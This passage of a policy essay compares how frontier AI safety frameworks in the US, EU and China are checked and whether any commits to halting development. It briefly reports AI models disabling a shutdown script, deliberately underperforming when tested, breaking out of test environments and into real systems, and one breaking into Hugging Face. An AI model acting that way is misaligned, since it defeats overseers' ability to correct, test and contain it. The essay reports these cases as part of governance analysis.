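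Money could also affect independence. METR says in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although companies have given it free access to models. Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Accenture has many other clients, so it doesn't depend on Anthropic to survive, but an investment of that size gives it a reason to stay on good terms with the company. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation or set standards for what evaluators may see and report.

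### Evaluators inside OpenAI

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on 12 September to match Anthropic's pledge of employee-level access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

The outside groups working with OpenAI have narrower tasks than a general check on the company. Apollo Research studies whether models try to undermine their developers' control. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month pilot in which six people will work at OpenAI, looking at training, tests and internal use. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will analyse what happens inside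 models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), who writes as thezvi, describes the terms on which Apollo Research can publish its findings about OpenAI. OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo Research can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the evaluators can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, the evaluators can say so and explain how this limits their conclusions.

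The rule on conversations could keep the public from learning about a serious breach. If an engineer tells an evaluator that managers ignored a failed test, but no document or log supports the account and OpenAI won't confirm it, the evaluator can publish only that OpenAI refused to confirm something. OpenAI might reasonably want to keep an employee's mistaken remark out of the published findings, but an employee's account may be the only evidence of how managers made a decision.

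These terms still give evaluators more freedom than METR had in June, when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) reported that it had worked under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post.

Many AI safety researchers say the November programme falls far short of what OpenAI promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz agrees that it doesn't meet Altman's pledge, though he praises the choice of evaluators and notes that OpenAI invited them voluntarily. He also accepts that the programme may satisfy the weaker promise OpenAI made at the White House in September.

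Even full access would not guarantee evaluators influence. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings carry little weight in decisions about frontier development. It suggests that developers state specific safety claims, which evaluators then try to verify or disprove. A company would find it harder to dismiss criticism of a claim it had made itself.

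### The White House accord

The weaker promise was part of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

- The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment.
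- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The accord would most visibly strengthen the arrangements at Google, because Google's framework doesn't mention a board committee or require outside evaluators. But the auditor assesses a company's controls, not whether a model is safe enough to release. A company could have monitoring that works as intended and still accept a risk that most people would reject.

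The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei described the accord as only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The accord leaves open whether its measures will later become law.

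### Government testing institutes

The US government's main testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI signed new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). NIST says CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

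Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, so refusals are less likely to distort the results. The UK's AI Security Institute also tests models from the leading companies, including Astra.

Neither institute licenses models. CAISI's agreements lead to "voluntary product improvements", so a developer could still release a model after a worrying result. The institutes can judge some aspects of a model's safety better than most outsiders, but the company decides how to act on their findings.

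### California, New York and the European Union

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state and may not make materially false statements about how they apply the framework. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. No official has to approve the framework or decide whether a particular model is safe enough.

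California's law therefore makes a company's promises enforceable without specifying how strong they must be. A company that promises precise safeguards takes on more legal risk than one that promises "appropriate" measures. Because Anthropic and OpenAI cover their legal duties in separate documents, breaking the Responsible Scaling Policy or the Preparedness Framework would not necessarily break the law.

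New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. The legislature's original version would have banned developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so a court could have had to decide whether a model was too dangerous to release. Later amendments removed the ban and brought the law much closer to California's. It now mainly requires developers to disclose their safety practices and follow them.

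The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Developers can show compliance by signing the voluntary Code of Practice, as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have done. Under the code, each company defines what level of risk is acceptable and must not proceed with a model whose risks exceed that level. In many cases it must also bring in independent evaluators.

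The European Commission can evaluate a model itself rather than accept the company's answer. It can also ask for stronger safeguards, restrict or withdraw the model in the EU, and fine the company up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers took effect only in August 2026, so there has been little time to see how the Commission will use them. They are much better suited to publicly released models than to models a company uses only in its American offices.

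### The bill Anthropic circulated in Congress

Anthropic has proposed a narrow federal power to block models. On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that, under the bill, the government could block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

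The bill would put the burden of proof on the government. A developer could release a model unless officials gathered enough evidence to persuade a judge, and much of that evidence would be inside the company. A licensing system would instead require the developer to show that its model was safe enough before releasing it. The word "imminent" could also exclude serious dangers, since someone using a model to make a biological weapon might need many months.

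Without limits on the power, a government could block a model to punish a company it disliked or to favour a competitor, and a court would make that harder. But safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. They also had reason for concern because the bill would not have required evaluators to hold a licence and would have overridden some state laws. Anthropic called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

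The bill is also weaker than the system Anthropic recommends in its own policy, where third parties would determine which developers' safety arguments are adequate. Under the bill, outsiders would make a binding judgement only in an emergency.

### Alleged breaches

Anthropic itself reported its best-documented breaches. Besides the late and altered tests it admitted to in October 2024, it said that some evaluations had left out basic ways of drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it try several times and keeping the best answer. It had also not designed its tests in one area to establish the sixfold safety buffer that its policy called for. Anthropic then extended the interval between tests from three months to six. The disclosure was unusually frank, but the company found the breaches, judged how serious they were and changed the rule without any outside ruling.

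In August 2025, 60 British politicians accused Google of breaking the safety commitments that AI companies had made at a summit in Seoul the year before. Google had made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 but did not publish safety information about it until weeks later. The company replied that it was meeting its commitments and that outside testers had examined the model. The Seoul commitments created no body to settle the disagreement.

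According to a September 2026 New York Times report, OpenAI's leaders dismissed internal safety concerns months before the company's models started breaking into other organisations' computers. Basu's summary of the report includes no response from OpenAI. Ignoring a warning may be reckless and still comply with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, because the framework lets leadership reject even the Safety Advisory Group's formal recommendations.

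In February 2026, a watchdog group called the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had violated its own framework and therefore SB 53. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity, and the group said the company had not applied the safeguards against misalignment that the framework requires at that level. OpenAI told Fortune it was confident it had complied with the law. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also act independently for long periods. California's attorney general would not say whether there was an investigation.

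A court would have to decide what OpenAI's sentence meant before ruling on the complaint. OpenAI can avoid the same dispute in future by making the requirement clearer or weaker.

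## Who judges compliance in China

Nobody judges whether a developer has complied with the AI-45° law, because it places no specific duty on anyone. The Shanghai framework is precise enough to check, but it is voluntary, so developers judge their own compliance. Chinese officials can keep an AI service from the public until it passes an assessment and can suspend it afterwards, but the assessment mostly concerns the content of the model's answers.

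### Who uses the Shanghai framework

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* lists the Shanghai framework among "independent proposals", separately from the work of China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). Shanghai AI Laboratory has state backing, but its guidance is not regulation.

The laboratory has mainly applied the framework to other developers' models, including all 18 in its 2025 risk report. There is less evidence about how it applies the framework to its own releases. It removed hazardous knowledge from the public version of Safin-1.5, which was a sensible precaution but doesn't show that it assigns its own models to a zone before release, or who would stop the release of a model in the red zone.

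It is also unclear whether any company has formally adopted the framework. The closest public link is with Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, whose staff helped write the companion for open-weight models. In August 2026, Z.AI delayed publishing the weights of its GLM-5.3 model by two weeks because it was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.AI then released the weights in stages, as the companion recommends for models in the yellow zone. But helping to write the guidance doesn't commit Z.AI to following it, and the company might have delayed the release anyway.

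The laboratory's director could still bring its ideas to regulators. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that Zhou Bowen, who introduced the AI-45° law, chairs a new AI safety working group at TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards. If the group put yellow and red lines into a national standard, officials could use them to assess other companies' models.

### How a company registers an AI service

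The main binding rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since 15 August 2023. They apply to services for the public in mainland China. A company must register any service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes general-purpose chatbots. The process has four steps:

1. The company tests the model, or pays someone else to test it, and writes a security assessment.
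2. It applies to its provincial cyberspace office, enclosing the assessment, the user agreement, the rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and the test questions.
3. The provincial office reviews the documents, tries out the model and forwards the application to the national CAC.
4. If the CAC accepts the application, the service gets a registration number and can open to the public.

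An app built on an already registered model goes through a simpler local procedure. Registration is now routine. In Shanghai, the number of registered services rose from 150 to 157 between 16 March and 3 April 2026, according to Fudan University's *Advancing AI as a "Nascent Industry"* (2026).

The company formally files a record with the regulator rather than applying for a licence, but the procedure works much like licensing because someone outside the company must accept the filing before launch. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind face no such requirement in the United States.

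### What the tests cover

TC260's *Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Service*, of February 2024, lists 31 risks that the assessment must cover.

| Category | Number of risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Content contrary to "core socialist values" | 8 | Inciting subversion, promoting terrorism, spreading false information |
| Discrimination | 9 | Bias by ethnicity, religion, sex or age |
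| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property, leaking trade secrets |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Damaging someone's reputation, exposing personal information |
| Unreliability in sensitive services | 2 | Seriously inaccurate answers in medicine |

The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks. It tests the model on at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. In a separate test, the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The 5% limit is a rare official rule against too much caution, and it precisely defines the upper side of the AI-45° law, at least for refusals.

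The 31 risks do not include a model helping to build a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or escaping human control. Under the document's general provisions, companies should pay attention to weapons, malware, and models that can deceive people or copy themselves. But the provisions set no minimum number of questions and no pass mark for these dangers, so companies can choose whether to include them in the test.

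The pass mark would also be far too low for severe risks. If a model gave dangerous help in 10% of independent attempts, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* found that the first national standards on AI security, issued in 2025, still focused on current harms, as the previous year's drafts had, and not on emerging frontier risks.

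### The power to suspend a service

Under the Interim Measures, officials can inspect a service and require the company to explain its training data and algorithms. If they find a violation that other laws don't cover, they can issue a warning and order the company to correct it. If the company refuses, or the case is serious, officials can suspend the service. A company that discovers illegal output must stop it, retrain the model to prevent it, and report it.

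These powers have two large gaps. The Interim Measures exclude organisations that develop or use a model without offering it to the public in China. The measures would therefore not cover an unreleased model like the one that broke into Hugging Face, although the break-in itself could violate other laws. Suspension also does little to stop people from using an open-weight model they have already downloaded.

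*Local detours on a narrow path*, an essay on how AI treaties might fail, cites Concordia AI's 2025 report on AI safety in China, which describes "campaign-style enforcement" that remains "selective and uneven". A company may therefore face intense scrutiny over issues that currently worry the leadership and very little over others.

The main concern is usually political. In September 2026, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on six kinds of AI risk and began with political security, including faked recordings that could cause unrest. Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, argues that companies worry most about breaking rules on politically sensitive content, because doing so could threaten their future business. Lee works at the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American organisation that focuses on technological competition with China.

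### The governance frameworks of 2025 and 2026

The CAC has been slow to add binding rules since it issued those on generative AI. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* explains that the CAC has instead kept its influence through TC260, which updates a non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework every year.

Version 2.0, published in September 2025, pairs specific risks with technical countermeasures. It also calls for an AI safety assessment system. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) singled this out as notable but warned that the science of measuring safety was immature in China and elsewhere. The new version also added a principle on preventing loss of control, a change that Wang Yingchun of Shanghai AI Laboratory called a "major leap" in a commentary on the CAC's website, China Daily reported.

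TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, published on 14 September 2026, is much more concrete about loss of control. It cites reports of models that disabled a shutdown script, deliberately did worse when they detected a test, or broke out of a test environment and into real systems to improve their scores. It also acknowledges that safeguards on open models are hard to maintain after release.

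TC260's framework grades risks by how intelligent a system is, and where and how widely people use it. This is closer to the Shanghai framework, which also considers a model's setting, than to OpenAI's capability thresholds. But TC260 calls innovation the first priority, and says only that China should study common guidelines for catastrophic risks.

Version 3.0 isn't binding, but companies have reason to follow it. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, told the state broadcaster 央视新闻 in *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that regulators can use it as a yardstick for companies, and that following it could also earn users' trust.

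In a second broadcast, 央视新闻's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies described a system that combines self-assessment by companies, verification by third parties, and reviews and spot checks by regulators. Wang Zhiwei, an official at a CAC technical centre, said China still lacks routine professional tests for contaminated training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components, and the strength of models' guardrails. Without guardrail tests, a regulator would struggle to check a company's claim that its model resists jailbreaks.

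The other recent rules add little on severe risks. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, mentions AI for the first time, but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* concludes that it creates no new binding obligations for AI developers. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes a strict 2026 ban on AI partners for minors, which addresses a different kind of harm. It also describes eight proposed standards for AI agents, including one for security testing. Six of the eight are priorities for the next year or two.

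China may pass a broader AI law. In 2025, Concordia AI saw no rush to pass one, but *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that officials have since announced plans for legislation covering the whole life cycle of AI. If its wording covered training and internal use, the law would close one of the largest gaps in the current rules.

### Voluntary commitments

Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the original signatories of the Seoul commitments in May 2024. Signatories promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds for severe risks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. In 2025, AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the commitments, though it called compliance patchy worldwide.

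In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies endorsed a separate set of AI Safety Commitments, coordinated by the AI Industry Alliance of China. They promised measures such as safety teams, red teaming and greater openness about their models. These promises are easier to keep than the Seoul ones because companies don't have to say in advance which risks would stop a release. AI Frontiers reports that DeepSeek was conspicuously absent from a second round in 2025.

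No one judges whether either set of promises is kept. The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, describes itself as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). It is a network of existing institutions that mainly represents China in international discussions, and it doesn't approve models.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank, tests AI models for safety. In February 2026 it expanded its benchmark to give frontier risks much more attention. Companies choose whether to take part, however, and ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that the 2025 round covered 15 models from only three companies, with most of the results anonymised. Customers can't use anonymous results to avoid a dangerous model, although the results can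 help the company that made it fix it.

Concordia AI is more independent of the developers. It runs a platform that monitors frontier risks, and in May 2026 it found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. It launched a new version of the platform in July. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reports that by August the platform's risk indices had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold. Concordia AI also helped write the Shanghai framework, so it is probably the closest thing the framework has to an outside judge, but it has no power to delay a release.

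### What Chinese developers publish

Chinese companies began to disclose more in the second half of 2026. According to an analysis that Thorbecke cites, developers had published a safety report for only 3.6% (about 31) of 857 model releases between 2021 and mid-September 2026.

Tencent (2026) announced the release of its Hy4 model on 4 November and said that the weights and system cards would follow within days. It then published an 81-page system card, and was the first major Chinese AI company to include independent evaluations of frontier risks. *Tencent launches Hy4 model to boost visual reasoning, AI safety* (Chang, 2026) reports that the company also limited the cybersecurity data it used in training to reduce the risk of misuse.

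Other companies took narrower steps. DeepSeek commissioned an outside assessment of whether its V4 Pro could escape human control, Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Alibaba kept the more powerful version of its latest flagship closed. DeepSeek had reportedly already been testing for frontier risks without publishing the results. In July 2026, before DeepSeek commissioned the assessment, the Future of Life Institute gave failing grades for safety to DeepSeek, xAI in the United States and Mistral in Europe.

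The steps Thorbecke describes are all measures for particular models, and none amounts to a safety framework. Shanghai AI Laboratory is the clearest example of a Chinese developer with a published framework, followed by Z.AI, which co-wrote the open-weight companion. Both documents are general guidance, not company policies, so an outsider who thought Tencent had released Hy4 too early would have no published threshold to cite.

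### Strong enforcement and severe risks

On one reading, China has stronger enforcement than the United States, but over less relevant risks. The evidence from 2026 mostly supports this.

| Check | Does it cover severe risks? | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| CAC registration | Only if the company adds its own questions | Yes, for public services in China |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | Yes, as guidance | Not by itself |
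| Shanghai framework | Yes | Only if the developer applies it |
| CAICT's tests | Yes, since February 2026 | No |
| Concordia AI's monitoring | Yes | No |

The opposing reading is that the state could apply its existing powers to severe risks faster than companies would strengthen voluntary policies. It already controls the release of chatbots to the Chinese public, so TC260 could add questions about weapons or hacking to the required test without a new law. The Interim Measures took effect less than nine months after the launch of ChatGPT. Version 3.0 now describes many of the relevant dangers, and Zhou chairs the working group that could write the standards.

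I find this persuasive about the rules, but the government would also need people who can run the tests. OpenAI relied on its own security experts to check Astra's attacks, and a provincial cyberspace office would need comparable skill. Responsibility is also divided. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists the CAC, several ministries and the military among the bodies with a role in frontier AI.

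The government's priorities could slow it down too. Its "AI+" plan aims for more than 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, so officials who delay popular products would work against another national target. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, before version 3.0 came out, a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term.

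If the leadership changed its mind, companies would probably comply quickly. But tougher registration tests would come too late to prevent an accident during training, and they would not stop a developer from publishing weights abroad unless the government extended the rules.

Dong Ting's argument for "proof, not promises" applies to both the United States and China. Dong complains that when an American company declares a model safe, outsiders often can't tell whether the company made the assessment alone. The same problem exists in China, where a registration number shows that the CAC accepted a service, but not how the model performed. Dong also concedes that a safety pledge without outside verification offers Washington little reassurance.

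The proposed remedy borrows from Cold War arms control, in which rivals used satellites and inspections because they did not trust each other. Developers would keep tamper-evident records of which model ran, which tools it used and what it did. Cryptographic methods could then prove to an outsider that something had happened without revealing the weights or the data. Dong accepts that governments would still argue over where to draw the red lines.

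Part of judging compliance is easier with China's open-weight models, because anyone with enough computing power can download one and repeat a test of its abilities. Records of use would be much harder to obtain, because someone running a copy on private computers could turn off logging.

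## Whether any framework commits to halting development

Of the frameworks in force in late 2026, only OpenAI's contains a plain instruction to halt development, and it applies only at the Critical level. Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to pause. It now promises to delay development only in certain situations that depend on what its rivals are doing. Google DeepMind makes the security of the model weights a condition of further development but has no explicit rule about stopping. The Shanghai framework, which is voluntary, calls for suspension in its red zone.

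### The 45-degree line and the red zone

The AI-45° law implies that developers should slow down when safety lags. If safety can improve by only 10 points a year, capability shouldn't improve by much more than 10, and if safety research stalls, capability development should halt. But Zhou accepted short-term swings and objected only to staying below the 45° line over the long term, without defining "long term". A developer could therefore train one more powerful model, promise that safety would catch up, and still comply with the AI-45° law.

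The red zone in the Shanghai framework is a definite stopping point, where Chen and colleagues treat suspension as necessary. But the developer may suspend development, deployment or both, so it could keep training a model as long as it didn't release it. The companion for open-weight models mentions only suspending release.

The guidance addresses developers in general, and each developer decides for itself when its safeguards are good enough for a model to leave the red zone. Chinese officials can suspend a public AI service under separate rules, which don't cover training.

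### OpenAI's halt at the Critical level

If an OpenAI model reaches Critical in biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack or AI self-improvement, the company must "halt further development" until it has specified which safeguards and security controls would meet a Critical standard. If a model reaches High and safeguards are missing, OpenAI only has to hold back its release, and can continue training if the weights are secure enough.

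The halt could be short. Read literally, it ends once OpenAI has specified a standard, which the company could do by writing a document. OpenAI would still have to put the safeguards in place before resuming, because a separate rule requires them to "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development. But the company writes the standard and decides whether it has complied.

"Further development" is also ambiguous, since it could mean only more training of the model that reached Critical or also include work on its successors. If OpenAI stopped training one model but used it to help build the next, it would satisfy the narrower reading but defeat much of the purpose of halting.

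OpenAI's framework also requires additional safeguards during development for models that the company forecasts will reach the Critical threshold, so its duties can begin before any test shows that a model has reached it.

### OpenAI's exception for careless rivals

OpenAI can lower its safeguards if another company develops or releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable protection. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, then conclude that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

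The exception covers the level of safeguards and doesn't mention the halt. But the halt lasts until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, so a lower standard could end it sooner.

These conditions limit how far standards could fall. If two companies both adopted the exception, neither could lower its safeguards to match the other's, because each would have to remain more protective than its rival. The danger comes from a third company with very weak safeguards, since the other two could be more protective than that company and still offer little protection.

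Rivals can also influence OpenAI's decisions even when it does not invoke this exception. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models and how well those companies protect them. OpenAI does not have to announce this publicly. The group must also try to make its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while reducing the risk, which would tend to favour narrow restrictions over a general halt.

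OpenAI now wants safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. If OpenAI put this into its framework, it could go further than the Critical rule, because missing evidence could stop a training run at any capability level.

### Google DeepMind's condition on further development

Google sets out when it will consider a model's risk acceptable for "further development or deployment". If a model has reached no threshold, its risk is automatically acceptable. If it has reached a CCL, Google considers two kinds of protection separately.

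Google requires measures such as monitoring and misuse filters before release and some internal uses, but it explicitly does not require them for further development. If a model reached the cyberattack CCL during training, Google could therefore keep training it without any of these measures.

Google DeepMind's framework sets only one condition for further development, which is that the model's weights are adequately secured. If they aren't, the risk isn't acceptable for further development, which implies that Google should stop until it has fixed the problem. But unlike OpenAI's framework, Google's contains no instruction to halt. Google can also decide that security below the recommended level is adequate, for example because other developers protect similar models no better.

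Google's rule for development gives little protection against a model that causes harm during its own training or testing. The model that broke into Hugging Face was still unreleased, and nobody had stolen it. The rule does have some logic, because customers can't misuse a model they can't reach, so the main danger from outsiders during training is theft.

### Anthropic's promise from 2023 to 2025

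The first Responsible Scaling Policy required Anthropic to pause training if a model approached a new safety level before the safeguards were ready. Williams and Freund describe this as a commitment to pause both development and deployment.

Anthropic's large revision of October 2024 made the policy more flexible but kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, according to the policy's changelog. In May 2025, version 2.2 still opened by describing the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless the company had safety and security measures that kept the risks acceptable.

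The promise already had an exception for rivals. Under version 2.2, Anthropic could lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection and so endangered the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate. Stopping was still the default, whereas under the current policy Anthropic's promise to delay applies only if it has good evidence about its rivals.

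Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy removed the general promise on 24 February 2026. Anthropic blamed the difficulty of meeting the higher standards alone and an "anti-regulatory political climate", which made government help less likely. It could have kept the promise by defining the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but said this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

Anthropic used to ask whether its safeguards kept risk below an acceptable level. Under the new policy, its Risk Reports must explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks that remain. Anthropic could therefore continue developing a model that posed a serious risk if it thought the benefits were large enough.

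### Anthropic's three promises about competitors

Appendix A of version 3.4 describes three situations in which Anthropic's duties depend on its competitors. Two of them involve "highly capable" models, meaning models that have crossed the threshold for automated AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic must know | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead | It has a highly capable model or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
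| Competitors have strong safety measures | It has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or close to one, can make such an argument | To delay as needed until it matches or exceeds those competitors' overall reduction of risk |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | It has strong evidence that the safeguard is a significant improvement and that it could adopt it at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

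Anthropic's promises to delay cover development as well as release, so they go further than a promise to delay release alone. Their weakness is that they apply only when Anthropic is comfortably in the lead or all its competitors have strong safety measures. If a competitor is close behind and has poor safeguards, Anthropic has no duty to delay, however incomplete its own safeguards are.

One careless competitor is enough to create this gap. Suppose four of Anthropic's competitors are about to build highly capable models, and only three have excellent safeguards. Anthropic would not have to match those three before continuing, because its promise applies only when all its relevant competitors can make a strong case for safety. It might still have to try to adopt their better safeguards, but it would not necessarily have to delay development.

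Anthropic's policy on uncertainty has also changed. When Anthropic couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 needed stronger safeguards, its earlier policy required it to act as if the model did. Appendix A requires Anthropic to delay only when it has clear or strong evidence about other companies, which often keep their most capable models and their security arrangements secret. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to know whether a situation applies, and says it will have to use its best judgement.

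The promises to delay also do not depend on whether a model could help create biological weapons. A model that could help a well-funded team design a new pandemic pathogen would cross one of Anthropic's thresholds, but it would count as "highly capable" only if it also crossed the threshold for AI research.

Outside these situations, Anthropic says it "would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" to make its models safer. In version 3.1 of the policy, five weeks after removing the old promise, Anthropic added that it might pause in other cases, and it called the revision mostly a clarification. The policy allows a pause, but Anthropic could consider one, decide against it and still fully comply.

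### The collective action argument

Anthropic defends the change by arguing that if a careful company pauses alone, the least careful developers will set the pace of development, and the company that paused may lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic therefore argues that a promise to pause regardless of what others do could make the world less safe.

To see when this is true, suppose a careful developer and a careless one can each pause or continue. The numbers are invented probabilities of a global catastrophe.

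| | Careless developer pauses | Careless developer continues |
|---|---|---|
| **Careful developer pauses** | 2% | 12% |
| **Careful developer continues** | 5% | 10% |

Anthropic's argument holds if the careless developer will continue whatever happens. In that case, if the careful developer pauses, the risk rises from 10% to 12%. The risk would fall to 2% if both paused, but the careful developer can't bring that about alone.

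But a pause might persuade the careless developer to stop. Let *p* be the probability that it does, and assume that the careless developer would otherwise continue. The expected risk after a pause, in percentage points, is 2*p* + 12(1 − *p*), or 12 − 10*p*. Continuing leaves the risk at 10, so with these numbers the careful developer should pause if it has more than a one-in-five chance of persuading the other to stop.

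In February 2026, Anthropic had some reason to think this chance was low, since its thresholds had done little to persuade governments and other developers to act. The outlook has since improved. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for frontier developers to act collectively, with government support, so that safety keeps pace with capability. OpenAI also paused some of its training in August. A rival that says it wants to slow down is more likely to respond to a pause, although it might be waiting for someone else to go first.

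The argument also assumes that the careful developer makes the world safer by continuing development. Its own models could cause a catastrophe, and its competition might make the careless developer hurry. If these effects raised the risk from 10% to 14% when both developers continue, pausing would be safer even if the rival never stopped. Anthropic gives no estimate that would settle which case is closer to reality.

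Anthropic's argument is much stronger against a pause of a year, or one with no end date, than against a short one. A company with a three-month lead could stop development for two months and still be ahead, so its rival would not set the pace. It could also keep studying and selling its existing models during the pause. Anthropic recognises this in its current policy, where it promises to use a significant lead to make its models safer, but it makes no similar promise for a short lead.

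Another problem is that every developer can believe it is the careful one. If both companies in the example decide the other can't be trusted, both continue and the risk stays at 10%, even though they could have reduced it to 2% together. Both also earn more by continuing, so the argument appeals to them whether or not it is correct.

This is a good reason to want a rule that applies to everyone, and Anthropic now says it wants one. Anthropic's October roadmap says that rules against releasing dangerous models may also need to address how fast research proceeds, according to *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (EconoTimes, 2026). *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the principles that Dario Amodei has proposed for legislation, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better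 successors.

*Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also urged federal pauses in AI training. Amodei called a general pause infeasible and undesirable in the same month, so Anthropic presumably means more limited pauses.

The collective action argument is a better reason for such laws than for removing the promise. Anthropic could have kept the duty to pause, with an exception for when it had strong evidence that pausing would increase the overall risk. OpenAI's exception has roughly this form, as did the one in version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy. With that exception, Anthropic would have had to justify continuing, whereas under its current policy someone who wants it to stop must usually persuade its executives.

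### The charge of a broken promise

Critics say that Anthropic broke its word. For more than two years, it had told the public that it would not train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and it removed this commitment as its models approached the point where keeping it would be difficult. A promise to stop matters most when stopping is hard, and if a company can withdraw the promise at that point, employees, customers and lawmakers have little reason to rely on it.

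Anthropic mainly replies that the policy was always a "living document". It adds that it changed the policy openly, before reaching the higher levels, and that the situation it fears, in which a careful developer pauses while careless ones continue, "has not yet arisen". In place of the promise it dropped, Anthropic offers more disclosure. In its Risk Reports, it must describe any gaps between its own safeguards and those it recommends to the industry, and admit when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if other companies' models are just as dangerous.

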